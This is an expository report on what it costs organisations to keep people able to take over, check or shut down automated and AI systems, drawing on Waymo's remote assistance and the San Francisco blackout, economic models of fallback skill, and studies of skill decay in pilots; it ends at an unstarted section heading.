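# What it costs to keep people able to take over from automated systems

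## What a human fallback is and what its cost consists of

Standby human capacity is the people, skills and equipment that an organisation keeps so that humans can take over an automated function, check its work or stop it. Airlines keep pilots who can fly without the autopilot, and nuclear plants keep licensed operators who rehearse accidents that rarely happen. The organisation pays for this capacity every year, whether or not the automation fails, and in a good year the spending has no visible result. Companies and public bodies that hand work to AI now face the same kind of cost, with far fewer rules about how much capacity to keep. The cost depends first on what the people are supposed to be able to do.

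Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had 3,000 cars in February 2026, which together drove over four million miles a week. For people to take over that driving tomorrow, there would have to be drivers on duty, vehicles they could drive, somebody who had noticed that the automation was no longer fit for the road, and a way to clear 3,000 driverless cars off the streets without blocking them. The closest thing to such a fallback in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) is a staff of about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any one time for the whole fleet. They answer questions that a car sends, and the car's software can use or reject the answer. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes a letter in which Waymo told a US senator that some American staff could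 prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, and that they had done so only in training.

### Three separate abilities

"Taking a function back" covers three abilities, and an organisation can pay for one and still lack the others. Manual competence is the ability to do the task without the automation. Oversight competence is the ability to detect the automation's errors and judge when to intervene. Shutdown competence is the ability to stop the automated system promptly and leave what depends on it in a safe state.

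Waymo's agents are all licensed drivers, but they have no steering wheel with which to drive the cars. They can also judge only the situations that a car flags, so no agent is watching if a car misreads the road and doesn't send a request.

Being skilled at a task does not make someone good at overseeing its automation either. Bainbridge (1983) gave two reasons in *Ironies of Automation*. People cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. And when a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more variables, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The human monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, even though the computer was introduced because the monitor's own judgement was not good enough.

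Shutting down an automated system can also require people, because a machine that has stopped is not always in a safe state. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo then ran about 1,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote agent for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests built up into a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo then suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. But many cars had already stopped in the wrong places, including in traffic lanes. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more,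 according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and stalled cars held up one ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", though others had suspected the cars' software.

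An organisation can also stop a system cleanly and then find nobody able to do the work. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what remains after an institution withdraws an AI system, argues that removing the system does not bring back the human judgement it displaced. The claim rests on older automation research, since neither of the paper's two cases (a hiring tool at Amazon and a Dutch system for flagging benefit fraud) measures lost skill. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the overseers of a high-risk system be able to monitor it, override it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state", but it does not list being able to do the system's job.

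### Bainbridge's argument about training

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automation and takes over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use (later experiments have measured how fast). A practised operator moves a process to a new level in a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the last correction. Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet a takeover calls for more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong. When she wrote, many of the people monitoring automated plants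 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants depended on skills the next generation of operators would never acquire.

Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice during a normal day at no extra cost, but a plant that hardly ever needs them to step in has to pay for that practice separately. Bainbridge's "final irony" is therefore that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". She suggested that operators either control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a high-fidelity one.

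Bainbridge hedged this conclusion with both "perhaps" and "may", and she gave no cost figures. It is most plausible as a claim about training per operator, because a highly automated plant may employ so few operators that the total cost of training falls even as the cost per operator rises. She also set limits on where it applies. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a failure runs its course in seconds, the protection has to be automatic because no person can react fast enough. That leaves the many functions that cannot just stop, such as flying an aircraft, and that fail slowly enough for a person to make a difference.

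Spending on training also may not produce competence at all. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's notion of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the human factors profession's reliance on training and procedures. Bainbridge had already described a version of this: plants train operators to follow instructions, then count on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

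### The cost formula

The yearly cost of standby human capacity, C, is

C = w(H + tR) + E + L

where w is the yearly cost of one employee, H the number of posts held only for standby, R the number of people with other jobs who keep the skill up, t the share of their working time that goes into keeping it, E the cost of equipment and instructors, and L the value of output lost when people do work that the machine does better.

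Most of the cost depends on whether the organisation relies on idle standbys (H) or on a share of working operators' time (tR). An idle standby has no other duties, so the organisation pays a full wage in case it needs them. A working operator already does a job that justifies the wage, ideally one close to the automated task, so the organisation pays only for the time spent staying in practice. Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year. Five idle standbys cost $500,000. Twenty working operators who each give 5% of their time use the equivalent of one full-time post, or $100,000, before equipment and lost output.

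The San Francisco blackout exposed a weakness in the cheaper arrangement. Remote agents are busy with ordinary requests, and one agent can serve dozens of cars as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. During the blackout, the cars ran into trouble all at once. Staff whose normal work fills their day have little time to spare when a failure multiplies that work, so an organisation that counts them as its reserve is relying partly on hours already taken up by their normal work.

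L is the easiest term to forget. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, an economic model of how organisations keep the ability to check automated work, point out that practising by hand gives up the speed, volume and cost advantages of full automation. Wages for the practice hours are already in tR, so L should include only the slower service and extra mistakes on the live work people take back. Practising on a simulator reduces L to zero but raises E. Which of Bainbridge's two remedies is cheaper therefore depends on how costly a human mistake on live work would be.

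The formula counts only what the organisation itself pays. In San Francisco, police officers and firefighters moved some of the stranded cars, and SFCTA records that both Waymo and the city thought the company relied too much on first responders. That labour was part of the cost of the fallback, but the city paid for it.

### How many posts fill one seat

H is usually larger than it looks, because a seat that must be occupied day and night takes several people. A year has 8,760 hours. An employee on a 40-hour week is paid for about 2,080 hours a year and works roughly 1,750 of them after holidays, sickness and other absences. Dividing 8,760 by 1,750 gives a coverage factor of 5.0 full-time posts per seat.

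The divisor of 1,750 hours is an assumption, though a well-supported one. OMB (2003), the US government's budget office, used 1,776 productive hours a year when costing federal work, which gives 4.9 posts. Liebert and Miller (2001), in *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails*, start from an employee's contracted hours and subtract vacation, sick leave, training, military leave and, if the contract says so, breaks. In their example of a control-centre job, this leaves 1,600 hours, which gives 5.5 posts. A fallback needs more training than most jobs, and a further 100 hours a year would reduce the divisor to 1,650 and raise the number of posts to 5.3. Those hours should then be left out of tR to avoid counting them twice.

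Official full-time-equivalent figures can understate how many people it takes to keep a seat filled all year. Current budget guidance from the White House (2025) counts paid leave as hours worked when it defines a full-time equivalent. Dividing the 8,760 hours in a year by the 2,080 hours in a full-time work year therefore gives 4.2 posts, which doesn't include cover for holidays.

For Waymo, 70 agents on duty around the clock imply about 350 full-time posts. Driving four million miles a week manually would take some 267,000 hours at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, or nearly 8,000 posts. Both figures are valid estimates of what it would take to keep humans in reserve, although the second is more than twenty times the first. Both grow with the fleet, which had reached 4,000 cars by October 2026 and which Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans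 to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio of agents to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty, or some 2,300 posts.

Some functions don't need overnight cover. In Liebert and Miller's other example, covering a post ten hours a day on weekdays takes 1.55 full-time positions. Whether a human takeover can wait until morning may affect the cost of a fallback more than anything in the training budget.

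### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between starting to train a replacement and being able to rely on that person. It adds to the cost in two ways. The first is that the organisation always has trainees on its payroll. If a team of ten loses one member a year and a replacement takes two years to train, two people at any time are being paid but cannot yet take over, and both count towards H.

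The second is a larger reserve, because skills keep fading while the organisation waits for help. Gan and Gan write that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve". In their hypothetical example, an organisation needs a capability of 1 throughout a failure, loses a tenth of its capability each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. If capability starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73 before help arrives. To stay at 1 or above, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. In general, if a share q of capability survives each period and the lead time is n periods, the starting stock must be 1/qⁿ⁻¹ times the requirement. The organisation needs a smaller surplus if people regain skill by doing the work during the failure, or if people already in training qualify in time.

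According to Gan and Gan, an organisation needs little or no human reserve if it has a second, independent check, can safely delay the decision or suspend the service, or can bring in outside experts soon enough. Robotaxis largely fit this description. Passengers have other ways to travel, and most adults can drive, so it would be absurd to pay 8,000 people to wait for Waymo's software to fail. It would be reasonable to pay for enough agents and street crews to clear the cars within minutes, which is shutdown competence and would cost a small fraction as much. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors when the company would add the capacity to respond faster.

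### What the evidence can say about cost

No single kind of evidence supplies every term in the formula. Economic models show how the terms move together, for instance whether a better machine makes it worthwhile to keep less human skill, but they use assumed values. Skill studies measure unaided performance, meaning how well people do without the automation. This is evidence about t, the amount of practice people need, but the studies rarely estimate what that practice costs. Field studies struggle to separate lost skill from other changes. Gan and Gan raise this caution about a study in which doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics had adopted it.

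Regulators' estimates come closest to actual prices for training hours and simulators, but they are forecasts, usually written before a rule takes effect, and they cover only the costs that rule adds. Staffing records give H directly but don't show whether the staff could do the job, and companies using AI publish few of them. When a senator questioned seven driverless-vehicle firms, none disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Case histories show which part of a fallback was missing when it was needed. They become public mostly because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to what a cheap fallback costs when it works.

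## Economic models of how much fallback skill an organisation keeps

The cost formula takes the amount of practice and the number of standby posts as given, but organisations choose both. Several recent economic models describe what a rational organisation would choose as its AI improves. In most of them, it lets human skill decline, even if its managers foresee the loss. The numbers in these models are illustrative rather than measured, so the models are more useful for identifying which facts about an organisation make a reserve of human skill worth paying for.

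### Why a better checker leads to less human skill

In Gan and Gan's model of oversight competence, an automated checker and human reviewers pool their evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. Sometimes the checker is down and the reviewers have to judge the work alone. Skill costs money to maintain, and 15% of it fades each period.

The measure of evidence comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, then

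share of errors detected = Φ(√(b + K + G) − 1.645)

where b is the evidence available to people without special training (0.25), K is trained human skill, G is what the checker contributes, and Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. The 1.645 is the threshold that holds false alarms at 5%. Gan and Gan compare three checkers, for which G is 2.25, 6.25 and 16. When a checker is down, G is zero.

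In the formula, extra skill improves detection less when the checker is better. For reviewers whose skill, K, is 2.46, one more unit of skill raises detection from 72.0% to 78.7% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.6% to 99.7% with the best. The unit costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the best checker has much less reason to pay for it. The remaining reason is that skill matters a great deal during an outage, but in the simulation a working period has only a 3% chance of leading into one, so the organisation gives that benefit little weight.

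The table shows where each organisation ends up after a long spell without outages, and what happens when one begins.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (K) | Detection, checker working | Detection, start of outage | Detection, ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
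| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Upgrading from the weakest checker to the best raises everyday detection from 86.8% to 99.3% but cuts detection at the start of an outage from 75.0% to 21.5%. Reviewers with no task-specific training would catch 12.6%. Detection during outages falls even though the simulated organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm of every error it misses. Over a long history, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest, but during outages it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the weakest.

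The quick recovery in the last column may be unrealistic, because training in the simulation takes effect one period after it starts. An organisation whose replacements need two years of training would stay near its lowest point for much longer, unless each period is about two years long.

The finding that a better checker makes human skill less valuable also depends on conditions that may not hold. Gan and Gan prove it for any false-alarm rate above 2.28%. At lower rates, a better checker can make skill more valuable, but only while the team detects fewer than half of the errors. The formula also adds human and machine evidence as if they were independent. If reviewers defer to the checker, or if reviewers and checker rely on the same faulty reference material, the sum overstates what the team can detect.

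### What a minimum standard would cost

An organisation that minimises expected cost gives little weight to rare outages. A regulator or a cautious board might require that reviewers be able to detect at least 50% of errors whenever the checker goes down. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of this rule for organisations that start with the same stock of skill. The rule adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701 per period, or about 15%.

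That 15% is small next to what the best checker saves. Even with the rule, the best checker costs the organisation 0.807 per period, a third less than the 1.203 with the intermediate checker. In this example, the organisation could meet the standard and keep about four fifths of the gain from upgrading. A stricter standard would cost more, since detecting 90% of errors without the checker takes a K of 8.31, 3.4 times what the organisation with the intermediate checker holds.

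An organisation keeps less skill when other people suffer most of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a K of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its detection at the start of an outage falls from 50% to 23%. The 50% rule now costs it something with every checker, at 0.030 per period with the weakest, 0.117 with the intermediate and 0.190 with the best. Liability, or insurance premiums that reflect the reserve, could make the organisation account for the other 70% of the harm. An organisation that bears less than 3.4% of the harm never invests in skill.

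That 3.4% threshold depends on how long outages last as well as how often they happen. If the checker is down a fifth of the time but outages are independent from one period to the next, the threshold rises to 6.1%. When outages are long, it is worth starting training after one begins, because the new skill will probably still be useful once people have learned it. An organisation can therefore learn little from an uptime figure of 80% about how much skill it should keep.

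### How lead time enlarges the reserve

Under Gan and Gan's lead-time rule, an organisation that loses 10% of its skill per period and gets no help for four periods must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times the skill it needs. For the 90% detection standard, this raises the required K from 8.31 to about 11.4. With a lead time of twelve periods, the organisation would have to start with 1/0.9¹¹, or nearly 3.2, times the skill it needs.

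A steady supply of trainees can eliminate this surplus. Suppose people who started training before the outage add 0.1 units of skill each period. A stock of 1 that loses 0.1 each period then stays at 1, so the organisation needs no surplus. A regular intake of trainees is therefore a close substitute for a large stock of experts. A hiring freeze is also more dangerous than it looks, because it stops the inflow and so raises the stock the organisation needs just as people start to leave.

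The rule follows from accounting, so it holds whether or not the organisation behaves optimally. It depends on the loss rate, which can be estimated by testing people as they work without the checker.

### Which workers get the practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models manual competence, which is the worker's ability to do the task when the AI can't. It distinguishes improvements in the AI's capability, or how good its output is when it works, from improvements in its reliability, or how often it works. A coding assistant that writes excellent code but is frequently offline has high capability and low reliability.

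In one model, a firm decides how much to involve each worker in a task over two periods. All the workers are worse at the task than the AI, so involving them lowers output now. But the practice builds their skill, which limits the drop in output when the AI fails and they have to work alone. The firm picks a target level of skill and involves each worker just enough to reach it, so the least skilled get the most practice. They have the most room to improve, so each hour of involvement adds more skill, and the firm has to raise their wages by less as they learn.

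If the AI will be more reliable in the future, the target is lower, because the firm expects to need the skill less often. A more capable AI doesn't change the target, since the worker's skill only matters while the AI is down. In Gan and Gan's model, however, a better checker reduces skill even if it fails just as often as before. The results differ because the people do different jobs on a normal day. A reviewer adds information even while the checker is working, so a better checker makes the reviewer's skill less valuable, whereas a standby driver adds nothing until the software stops, so only the frequency of stops matters. Predicting how much skill an organisation will keep requires knowing which of these jobs its people do.

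The advice to train the weakest workers most doesn't apply to a standby crew, because workers in the model don't interact and each one backs up only their own share of the work. An organisation that can send any failure to a few experts may do better to concentrate practice on them. The model also assumes that people who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, so it doesn't address how to maintain the best people's skills.

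Reliability raises the price of skill while lowering its value. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers learn both from working alongside the AI and from handling its failures. To keep a worker's skill constant, the firm must route at least this share of the work through them:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which skill fades and φ is the rate of learning. Take γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values from one of the paper's illustrations. If the AI fails 45% of the time, h is 57%. At a failure rate of 10% it is 86%, and at 1% it is 98%. Holding skill constant under a very reliable AI would mean giving up nearly all of the automation.

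*The Institutional Window* (2026), which builds on this result, calculates that a radiology department would have to let its radiologists read more than 90% of cases without decisive input from the AI. It also examines what happens if people learn from actively checking output that turns out to be correct. The required share of cases still rises as the AI becomes more reliable, unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure, but the rise can be much smaller. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much, then with the same values the share rises from 45% to 54% as the failure rate falls from 45% to 1%. A department that has radiologists commit to a reading before they see the AI's answer might therefore need far less AI-free work than the formula implies.

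### Who pays for skill that workers can take with them

People can resign and take their skill to another employer. Singh and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's argument in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962). If a skill is equally useful everywhere, a trained worker can get paid its full value by any employer. A firm that pays for the training must then match that wage to keep the worker, so it recovers none of the cost. Becker concluded that in a competitive market, workers pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. Firms share the cost only of skills that are useful to them in particular.

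By this reasoning, a company would willingly pay its engineers to learn to restore its own systems by hand, but would be reluctant to pay for their general ability to program without AI, even though fallback work needs both.

Singh and colleagues add competition between two identical firms. The market sets the wage for each level of skill, so the firms can't compete on pay and instead attract workers with jobs that build skill. This can shift practice from the least skilled workers to those just below the AI's level, who have the most to gain in future pay and whose involvement reduces the firm's output only slightly. If what a job teaches has little effect on which firm workers choose, mobility reduces investment in skill, as Becker's argument implies. If it has a strong effect, firms may invest more than they would without competition.

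A firm can also profit from workers its rival has trained. In one example, one firm involves its workers fully in the first period and the other doesn't involve them at all. Workers then choose again between the firms and split equally between them, regardless of which firm trained them. The firm that did the training earns 7.465 per worker, while its rival earns 7.732. This shows that free-riding can be more profitable, but not that it usually is. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, which few organisations would put into service. If the mechanism operates in practice, requiring every firm in an industry to give workers a minimum amount of practice would remove the free-rider's advantage.

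### Paying people to stay alert

A skilled reviewer also has to make the effort to check. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School finds that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

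In a simple model, an AI errs with probability p, and an employer who can't observe effort pays a reviewer R for each correct answer. A reviewer who makes effort e catches a share e of the errors, at a personal cost of e²/2. Because a reviewer who approves everything is still paid whenever the AI is right, checking adds only Rpe to expected pay, and the reviewer's best choice is e = Rp. To get half of the errors caught, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer if the AI errs in 10% of cases, 50 if it errs in 1%, and 500 if it errs in 0.1%.

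More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy. Yin and colleagues show that the necessary payment still grows without limit as errors disappear, although the minimum they derive grows much more slowly than 1/p.

The proof requires that pay never falls below zero, so the employer can't fine a reviewer for a missed error. This condition fits people who are paid per item to label data, but it fits radiologists less well because they can lose their job or licence over a serious miss. Such penalties can keep people attentive without a huge reward for every correct answer, but their effect is limited by how much the person has to lose.

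Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If 5% of tasks contain a deliberate error and the reviewer earns a bonus of 10 for each one caught, the same reviewer again catches half of all errors. The expected bonus is 0.25 per task, however rarely the AI itself errs. The employer must also pay to create errors that are hard to distinguish from real ones. This still seems the most promising answer to the paradox, because it replaces a cost that grows without limit with a fixed one. Planted errors also give people practice at finding mistakes, which they otherwise rarely get when the AI is reliable.

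Without such a scheme, firms may delay adopting the AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Earlier work by Athey and colleagues (2020) considers a similar option to the last. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes that work, people make less effort to gather information when an AI usually decides, so an organisation may do best to leave decisions with people or even hold back investment in the AI's reliability. Knowledge at Wharton also reports a cheaper design, in which the AI has predictable weaknesses so that reviewers know where to look.

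### Choosing to lose skill

Caosun and Aral (2026) show in *The Augmentation Trap* that an employer can foresee the whole decline in skill and still prefer it. In their model, when a worker hands a share u of the work to AI, their skill gradually falls towards a share 1 − u of its full level. Part of the AI's contribution is independent of the worker's skill, and the rest grows with it.

A worked example shows why the employer accepts the loss. Let output be S + 0.85u − 0.15u², where S is the worker's current skill, with full skill equal to 1, and u is the share of work given to the AI. Skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year and the employer discounts the future at 10% a year, both Caosun and Aral's baseline values. The employer's best choice is to give the AI a third of the work. Output immediately rises by 27%. Skill then falls towards two thirds of its original level, and output eventually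 settles 7% below where it started. But output stays above its starting level for more than five years, and these early gains are enough to raise its present value by about 1.7%.

Managers with short horizons hand more work to AI. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who plans for three years hands over 26% of the work, while a worker who plans for ten years would hand over 14%. The worker's skill ends up at 0.75 under the manager's choice and 0.86 under the worker's own. The "augmentation trap" is the case in which this difference leaves the worker worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses to the later skill of the people they supervised.

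The model has no outages, so skill matters only for everyday output. An organisation that also needs its people as a fallback should therefore keep more skill than the model recommends. Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI always reduces skill, which could bias the recommendation in the opposite direction because it rules out tools that teach and new abilities that replace the old ones. If AI use stops, half of the lost skill returns in 2.3 years, but that figure follows from the assumed rate of 0.3. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) use a separate model and find that more AI assistance can lower productivity once skill responds to it, so the basic result doesn't depend on Caosun and Aral's equations.

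When AI mainly substitutes for expertise, their model can also split a workforce permanently. Experienced workers use the AI sparingly and reach their full potential, while novices rely on it and lose all their skill. This threatens the supply of trainees that would otherwise make a large reserve unnecessary. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff, where juniors become seniors only by practising on work that the AI doesn't cover. As the AI covers more, the firm produces fewer seniors. In the baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, then 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do the work that the AI doesn't cover falls much earlier and further, by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050. These dates depend on the assumed speed at which AI absorbs expert knowledge, which Catrinescu calls the model's least identified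 parameter. The finding that capacity falls before output is more robust, and it means that a firm that monitors only its output will notice the loss late.

### When a small reserve is the right choice

An organisation can be right to let a skill lapse. Caosun and Aral identify tasks, such as data entry and templated correspondence, on which AI alone produces more than the worker ever did. If an interruption in these tasks causes only a delay, there is little reason to pay people to stay in practice.

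Even where errors matter, other protections can be cheaper than skill. Gan and Gan's organisation with the best checker detects only 21.5% of errors when that checker goes down. If it kept a spare checker no better than the weakest of the three, by their formula it would detect about 53% at the start of an outage, and about 47% even with no trained reviewers. The spare alone would therefore catch more errors than the reviewers alone, provided that it keeps working when the main checker fails. Two checkers that run on the same cloud service or share the same underlying model may fail together.

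Reviewers can also flag work more readily. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the share of faulty work it detects at the start of the outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill. But reviewers then hold up four times as much sound work when the organisation is already short of help, so this approach works best where delays do little harm. At the extreme, the organisation holds back all work until the checker returns, which requires no checking skill, but the service must be able to stop safely.

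The average results also favour a small reserve if errors are equally common and equally harmful at all times. The organisation with the best checker then misses fewer errors overall because it does so well between outages. If errors during outages were about 2.7 times as frequent or as harmful as at other times, and both organisations kept the same policies, the best and weakest checkers would lead to the same total harm. Above that multiple, the organisation with the weaker checker and more skilled people would do less harm. A multiple of 2.7 is plausible when one faulty software update both disables the checker and introduces new errors.

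A patient attacker would wait for an outage that follows a long quiet spell. At the start of such an outage, the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% on average. A minimum standard that applies on every date protects against this timing, but only for the kinds of error it covers. Meeting a strict standard through human skill alone can take far more skill than an organisation holds. The organisation with the intermediate checker would need 6.3 times its current skill to detect 99% of errors without the checker at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gan and Gan therefore expect a second checker, delayed decisions and suspension of the service to provide more of the protection in such cases.

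## Experiments and field studies on how fast unused skill fades

In the cost formula, t is the share of working time that people spend keeping up a skill. It depends on how fast unaided performance declines without practice and how much practice prevents the decline. Psychologists have studied the speed of decline since the early twentieth century, mostly in people who learn a task and then stop doing it for a while. Automated work is more complicated because people use some parts of a job constantly and others hardly ever.

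### When practice stops completely

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results, covering 8,719 people, from studies that trained adults on a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. After gaps of more than a year it was 1.27, so the average person would have ranked at about the tenth percentile of the newly trained group. In their discussion, they instead give 1.4 for these long gaps and describe people performing "at less than 92%" of their earlier level. The 92% is actually a share of people, because an average person who lost 1.4 standard deviations would score below about 92% of the newly trained group.

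People lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and more when researchers scored accuracy (1.00) than when they scored speed (0.32). Checking an AI's work is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most, so both comparisons suggest that this skill takes more work to maintain than a manual one. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because researchers scored 95 of the 109 cognitive results for accuracy, compared with 50 of the 69 physical ones. Also, 88% of the results came from laboratories.

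The review is a poor guide to how fast skill fades. Half of its results come from gaps in practice of one to seven days, and only three come from gaps of more than a year. The average loss was larger after a week or less (1.01) than after one to three months (0.65). Skill doesn't return without practice, so the difference probably arose because the mix of tasks varied between the shorter and longer gaps.

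Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, had enough data to estimate a monthly rate of loss only for skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation, surgery and flying. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article that appears to use the same 457 reports, compares these losses with the gains from training. People lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without using the skill, and half of their gain in speed after about 13.

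Tatel also found that accuracy on real-world tasks fell by about 0.05 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.16 on artificial laboratory tasks, so a budget based on the older laboratory studies may include more practice than a workforce needs. Accuracy fell more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task, including earlier tests of the same skill, but Tatel found no such benefit for speed.

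*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) combined 111 results from research relevant to workplace training and found a smaller average loss, 0.38, with no clear linear relation to the length of the gap. Applying Tatel's monthly rate to an organisation's staff therefore gives a rough guess, which the organisation should replace with its own test results.

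### Pilots who fly every week but rarely by hand

Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots were volunteers and averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. They flew an arrival with the autopilot, then with only a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), and then with neither.

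The pilots still flew well by hand. With neither aid, they left their course on 1 of 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. With the autopilot, the figures were 0 and 1. The difference was not statistically significant, although with only 16 pilots, a real difference could easily go undetected. Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with neither aid.

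The mental skills needed for manual flight had faded more. When the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. When the researchers disabled the warning system and made instruments fail, the pilots had trouble recognising the failures.

None of the 16 pilots practised beacon navigation even occasionally, so lack of practice could explain part of the contrast. But an older experiment found the same pattern when practice was equal. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots kept the control skills they had learned well, but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

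Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, but only 7% of the time when they flew with neither aid. How often a pilot's mind wandered under automation was associated with how well that pilot did on the cognitive tasks. If attention is the cause, a pilot who follows the computer's work closely gets some practice at no extra cost. Alternatively, weaker navigators' minds may wander more because they find it harder to follow what the computer is doing.

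Other simulator studies suggest that hand-flying fades too, if the test is strict enough. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline. The airline rostered nearly all of them for the study, which avoided the bias of testing only confident volunteers. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. After the autopilot failed, each pilot had to follow the landing beam by hand to within one dot on the cockpit scale, the licensing limit. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded that limit. Casner and colleagues had used a looser one, counting a pilot as off course only when the indicator reached the end of its scale.

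The captains had over four times as many flying hours, so experience did not protect them. But they were on average 20 years older, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers' sessions had included manual flying. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

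*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) partly separates these explanations. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total experience or time since flight school. This is still a correlation, because the study did not assign pilots different amounts of practice. It agrees with an earlier study by Ebbatson, in which flying in the weeks before a test mattered more than career hours. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend giving long-haul crews tailored training or more short-haul flights. The short-haul flights would provide practice on trips the airline has to staff anyway.

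Pilots may not notice that they need practice. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had rated their skills higher than the simulator results justified. Asking staff whether they feel ready is therefore a poor way to set a training budget.

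### What happened after doctors and programmers began using AI

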